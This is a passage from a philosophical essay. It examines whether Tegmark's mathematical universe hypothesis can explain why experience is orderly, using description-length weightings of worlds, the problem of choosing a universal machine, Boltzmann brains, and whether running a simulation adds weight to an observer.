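The case for the second step begins by counting the ways experience could continue. A hundred more bits could arrive in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰, and very few of them continue the earlier pattern. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagines a Great Programmer who runs every computable universe. He shows that almost all possible histories are irregular, meaning that no program much shorter than the history could produce it. There are 2ⁿ histories that are *n* bits long, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs that are more than 20 bits shorter, so these programs can produce fewer than one history in a million. He concludes that in most universes nobody could learn from experience.

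Aaronson gives a more vivid version. Suppose π is a normal number, so every string of digits appears in it as often as any other of the same length. Then your entire life history, in some code, occurs in π infinitely many times. There is only one flesh-and-blood you, so you are infinitely more likely to be one of the copies in π. Every possible continuation of a given length would follow your life so far equally often, and nearly all would be gibberish.

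Aaronson's own, slightly different objection is that you might also be living in the digits of *e* or √2, and nobody knows how to say which is more likely. A theory on which all these copies exist therefore doesn't help you predict what you will see next.

A functionalist will deny that a string of digits is alive, for the same reason she denied that Alice's film was. But this does not save Tegmark's view, because his multiverse also seems to include structures whose laws hold until noon tomorrow and then fail, and until noon the people in those structures are as well organised as we are.

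### Infinite crowds of the same size

*Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe* quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who argues that the hypothesis destroys induction, our practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. His reason is that infinitely many describable worlds match ours until one second from now and then turn to jello or a pile of beans. Tegmark's defenders would like to say that there are more orderly worlds than these, but Bulldog replies that this makes no sense when both collections are infinite. Mathematicians count two infinite collections as the same size if they can pair off the members. By this standard there are as many prime numbers as whole numbers, because we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 5, 4 with 7 and so on.

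Bulldog imagines an endless row of galaxies, each with ten billion people who are right about their world and one who is deceived. The deceived people from the first 100 trillion galaxies then move into the first galaxy, those from the next 100 trillion move into the second, and so on. Every galaxy ends up with 100 trillion deceived people and ten billion others, although nobody has been born or died. Bulldog argues that if moving people can change which group is rarer, the rarity of deceived people cannot be a reason to think you are not one of them. He concludes that only someone like God could guarantee that we are not deceived.

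Alexander answers that this way of counting would also lead to absurd conclusions. If there are infinitely many worlds with ten billion people each, then infinitely many people are the richest in their world and infinitely many are not. Counting by pairs would make your chance of being the richest either undefined or one half, and the same would hold for being the tallest, the ugliest and so on. If each chance were one half, your chance of having none of ten such distinctions would be about one in a thousand, yet almost everybody has none. So anyone who believes in infinitely many people, for whatever reason, needs another way to assign chances.

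That is a good answer to Bulldog, but Tegmark still has more to do than an ordinary cosmologist. A cosmologist can at least ask how many people there are, on average, in a given volume of space, because people in galaxies have positions. Mathematical structures are not spread out in a space, so Tegmark has no volume to average over.

### Weighing worlds instead of counting them

The standard reply is to use a measure, a rule that gives each world a weight. The weights must add up to 1, so infinitely many worlds cannot all have the same weight. If each weight were zero, the total would be zero, and if each were the same positive number, the total would be infinite. Unequal weights can add up to 1, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do.

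Tegmark suggests weighting structures by the length of their descriptions. If only computable structures exist, as he proposed in 2007, each has a finite description, which we can write as a string of bits. A description of *n* bits gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ. This is the fraction of the line between 0 and 1 taken up by numbers whose binary digits after the point start with that string. The string 101, for example, starts every number from 5/8 up to 6/8, an eighth of the line. As long as no description is the beginning of another, these stretches don't overlap, so the weights add up to no more than 1.

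Tegmark's earlier article *Parallel Universes* explains that this rule gives equal weight to all infinite strings of bits, but not to all structures. Standish's *Why Occam's Razor* explains the idea more intuitively. An observer reads only finitely many bits of an infinite string, and the rest are "don't care" bits, which can take any value. A shorter description leaves more bits free, so more strings contain it.

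We can now compare an observer in chaos with one in a lawful world. Suppose that describing the observer directly, memories included, takes *B* bits. If we add *m* bits of random surroundings, each description is *m* bits longer, but there are 2ᵐ of them. Their total weight is

2ᵐ × 2⁻⁽ᴮ⁺ᵐ⁾ = 2⁻ᴮ

The lower weight of each longer description exactly cancels the greater number of them, so all the random surroundings together weigh about 2⁻ᴮ. The other way to describe the observer is to state some simple laws that produce a whole universe, and then say where in it she is. If the laws take *L* bits and the location takes *K*, this description weighs 2⁻⁽ᴸ⁺ᴷ⁾. It outweighs the random surroundings only if *L* + *K* is less than *B*. The table uses small numbers for illustration.

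| What we describe | Bits | Number of descriptions | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observer alone | 50 | 1 | 2⁻⁵⁰ |
| The observer and 10 bits of random surroundings | 60 | 1,024 | 2⁻⁵⁰ |
| Simple laws (20 bits) and her location (10 bits) | 30 | 1 | 2⁻³⁰ |

Here the lawful world outweighs all the chaotic ones of this size by 2²⁰, or about a million to one.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, proposes choosing the theory with the shortest total description of its laws, starting conditions and observer's location, and gives rough figures for the real world. He guesses that a program for known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, which makes *L* about 160,000 bits, or perhaps a tenth of that if the program were written cleverly. Picking out the Sun from all the stars there have ever been takes about 75 bits, the Earth another 3, and one person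 among seven billion another 33, so *K* is about 111 bits. Nobody knows *B*, but a human brain has around a hundred billion neurons. If describing it took one bit for every thousand neurons, *B* would still be about 600 times *L* + *K*.

These figures leave out chance events. If the laws are probabilistic, the lawful description must also include any lucky outcomes that the observer's existence depended on. Specifying them could take a great many bits, though outcomes that made no difference to her cancel out, just as random surroundings do. The comparison also favours order only for complicated observers. A being simple enough to describe in fewer bits than the laws of physics would more probably find itself in chaos.

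The rule has to count the bits needed to specify a location, or it would be useless. Hutter joins the whole numbers in binary, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, into one endless string. A very short program generates this string, and it contains every finite string, including one that encodes our universe. But saying where that code begins takes about as many bits as writing it out. Hutter calls such a theory "a theory of nothing". The same holds for π. Each copy of you there takes roughly *B* bits or more to locate, and later copies take more, so infinitely many copies need not weigh more than about 2⁻ᴮ altogether.

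The weights also make worlds that turn to jello less likely. If the laws fail at a particular second of someone's life, the description has to specify that second, which usually takes about 32 bits for a life of a hundred years. All the random sequels to that second together weigh less than a four-billionth as much as the lawful one. But such a life has about three billion seconds, and the risks add up. If the instruction to break the laws takes *c* bits, the total risk is roughly 2⁻ᶜ, which is small only if *c* is large.

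### Which language to use

How many bits an instruction takes depends on the language it is written in. Tegmark admits that this is a major concern and that he has no obvious candidate for the right language. Alexander imagines a language in which the single bit 1 stands for the Harry Potter universe. No universe would be simpler in that language, so we should expect to live in the Harry Potter universe if we used it to measure simplicity.

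The physicist Müller gives a sharper example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. A million coin tosses are recorded as a string of bits. On an ordinary computer, the chance that a random program would print this string is about 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. But we could build a second computer that prints the string whenever its program starts with 0. If the program starts with 1, the second computer ignores that bit and runs the rest as the first computer would. It can compute everything the first can, but the chance that a random program prints the string is now more than one half.

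Schmidhuber thinks the choice of machine is not important. A translator can always convert programs for one machine into programs for another. A translator *c* bits long lowers a weight by a factor of at most 2ᶜ, however long the history is. In a new language, our comparison still favors order if the two translators, one in each direction, are together shorter than the gap between *L* + *K* and *B*. With a gap of a hundred million bits, only a language with something like a particular observer already built into it would reverse the result.

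But such languages exist, and we need a reason to exclude them. Müller's coin-tossing machine seems obviously contrived to us because we start from ordinary computers. Someone who started from his machine would think ordinary computers lacked a basic instruction.

Müller tried to find a neutral standard. He imagined a random walk that moves from each computer to one that it imitates. Because ordinary computers have difficulty imitating contrived ones, he hoped the walk would spend most of its time among the ordinary ones. He proved that this fails for the set of all computers, because the walk can continue forever through a series of machines that each imitate a slightly altered copy of themselves. He argues that every other attempt would fail too, since one can always rename the things that the strings describe, and nothing in the mathematics favours one set of names.

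In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026), Müller therefore accepts only predictions that hold for every universal machine. For example, someone who has seen only 1s for long enough should expect another 1, whichever machine is used. This is reasonable as mathematics, but "long enough" depends on the machine. We have each had only finitely many experiences, and for any finite run of them, some machine makes chaos more likely than order to come next.

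### Whether weight is the fire under another name

Even with an agreed language, someone could ask why short descriptions should matter to what anyone experiences. Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, compares mathematics to an urn of objects. The only way to draw one out using only mathematics is to describe it, and a string of a million zeros is much easier to describe than most strings of that length. This is a good reason to prefer description length to an arbitrary rule. But we describe mathematical objects in order to talk about them, and it is not obvious that an object being easy to talk about makes anything likelier to happen to the people in it.

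Standish avoids choosing a machine by letting each observer interpret the strings. Simple worlds then get more weight because of how observers read strings, rather than because of a language imposed from outside. Standish faces the same difficulty that Moravec did with his rock, because the observer who reads the strings is herself part of what some string describes.

*Genesis of a Pythagorean Universe* (2014) objects that Tegmark first treats all mathematical structures as equal and then gives simple ones more weight. The objection is fair, but the paper's conclusion that someone chose our laws on purpose does not follow from it. Tegmark objected to an unexplained choice of which structures exist, so he needs to explain why some have more weight than others.

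He could say that the weights only express our uncertainty about which structure we are in. But *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) observes that writers on these measures usually treat them as facts about reality, like the probabilities in quantum mechanics. They have good reason to, because if the chaotic observers are all equally real, our uncertainty alone does not justify expecting order.

Tegmark might reply that weights are mathematical too, since they are just numbers assigned to structures. But so is every other possible assignment, including those that favour chaos. Chen's label for the actual arrangement of a field had the same problem. Something other than mathematics seems to be needed to make one assignment the right one. This would be a strange sort of fire, because it comes in degrees and needs no matter. It would therefore not show that minds have to be physical, but it would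 mean that there is more to existence than mathematics.

Müller is open about this when he defends his theory, algorithmic idealism, against criticism from the philosopher McQueen. According to the theory, you are at each moment only a pattern of bits, not located in any world. Another pattern follows at random, and the patterns that a good method of induction would predict are more likely to follow. Müller proves that such a pattern has some chance of developing, in the long run, exactly as if it belonged to a world with simple laws, and that this chance is greater for simpler worlds. He therefore derives order instead of assuming it. But since there is no world to carry one pattern into the next, he has to postulate a law of nature that acts on the patterns directly. He adds that being such a pattern does not imply being conscious, so we could not use the law to determine whether an abstract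 person with a headache feels pain.

McQueen asks what the theory's chances are chances of. If a self moves from pattern to pattern, he argues, it might leave one without a self. You could be talking to a relative whose self had moved to an unlikely, chaotic pattern, and nobody would be there to hear you. If a self is just a series of connected patterns, nothing connects them, because every possible next pattern exists and none is nearer in space or time than the others. Müller replies that no self moves and that no pattern becomes a zombie when another follows. He adds that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean. But different people can together check quantum probabilities against observed frequencies, which nobody can do with a private chance. Both McQueen and Müller accept that this part of the theory needs more work.

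### Physical worlds that are large enough

A seemingly simpler view is that only physical people have experiences. Then there is nobody in π, and worlds that turn to jello contain no one unless something physical has their structure. This would solve the problem in a small universe with a short history.

If our universe lasts long enough and its particles keep fluctuating at random, they will occasionally form a working brain with a full set of false memories. Such a brain usually falls apart at once. Cosmologists call these Boltzmann brains, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, and in some cosmological models they vastly outnumber ordinary observers. If you concluded that you were probably one of them, you would also have to conclude that your memories of physics were false, including your memories of the physics that led you to that conclusion.

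Alexander plays down the danger with a calculation. He assumes one Boltzmann brain every 10⁵⁰⁰ years and a universe about 10¹⁰ years old, and finds that ordinary observers far outnumber Boltzmann brains even if universes suited to life are extremely rare. He calls his numbers "extremely made up". A more basic problem is that he counts only the early period, when there are still stars, whereas most of the Boltzmann brains in a universe that lasts forever appear later.

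Tegmark uses the argument from order himself. He considers a structure that contains every solution to the equations of a classical field, with no restriction on the initial conditions. Most observers in it would be unstable, disembodied brains, so he rules it out as the structure we live in. Cosmic inflation, a very rapid early expansion, may avoid this by making large regions smooth, but there is no agreed way to compare infinite numbers of observers there either. Tegmark says that since cosmologists have not solved this problem for ordinary space, it can hardly rule out his multiverse in particular. Aaronson agrees that the problem is the same, but takes this as a reason to be more suspicious of both.

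McQueen and Müller point out that even a complete physical description would not tell you how confident to be that you are an ordinary observer rather than a Boltzmann brain. It could tell you how many of each share your present state, but you would still need a further principle, such as treating all of them as equally likely. On Müller's own theory the numbers are irrelevant, because an ordinary sequel to your present state is much easier to predict than sudden disintegration. McQueen objects that a Boltzmann brain might unconsciously register the chaos around it, which would make its disintegration predictable. Müller answers that almost all Boltzmann brains would carry no information about their surroundings, because they formed by chance.

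People who require a physical world have one advantage over Tegmark. If a cosmological model contains too many Boltzmann brains, they can suppose that the model is false and that those brains do not exist. Tegmark can deny that we live in such a structure, but he still has to count it among the structures that exist, so his only option is to give its inhabitants little weight.

### What each side may conclude

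The order we see is good evidence against the view that all abstract observers exist and count equally. It is not evidence against abstract observers in general, because someone who believes in them can deny that they count equally. If observers in simpler worlds count for more, we should expect to live in one of the simplest worlds that can contain observers like us. Alexander sees this as a point in favour of the weighting, since it would explain why people can understand physics. But the explanation is only as good as the reason for choosing that weighting, and at present the best reason is that it predicts the order we observe.

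Those who think that experience requires instantiation should not count the order we observe as a success for their view either. Instantiation allows an orderly world but does not predict one, since a chaotic structure could have been instantiated instead. They can sensibly say that we should believe in no more observers than we have evidence for, but that argument does not depend on the order we observe.

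The two sides also disagree about whether running a simulation can create a person. Functionalists who require implementation think that running the right program does, while Tegmark thinks the simulated person already exists and asks whether running the program makes her exist "more".

Whether running a structure on a computer adds weight depends on what the weight is assigned to. If a structure's weight is fixed by its own description, running it changes nothing. If an observer's weight is instead the sum over all the ways of locating her, each computer adds another way, which consists of stating our laws, saying where the machine is and explaining how to read it. A hundred computers that are equally easy to locate would then add about a hundred times as much weight as one, but they would not create a new person. The added weight would matter most for someone whose own world is complicated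 to describe, because she had little weight to begin with.

It is hard to say how the extra weight would affect her. It cannot make a headache hurt more, because her structure is unchanged. If weight affects only what people should expect to experience, then running the simulation does her no harm. If it also affects how much her pain matters, then starting the program is a serious act even though she existed all along, and Tegmark would have a reason much like the functionalist's to leave the computer off.
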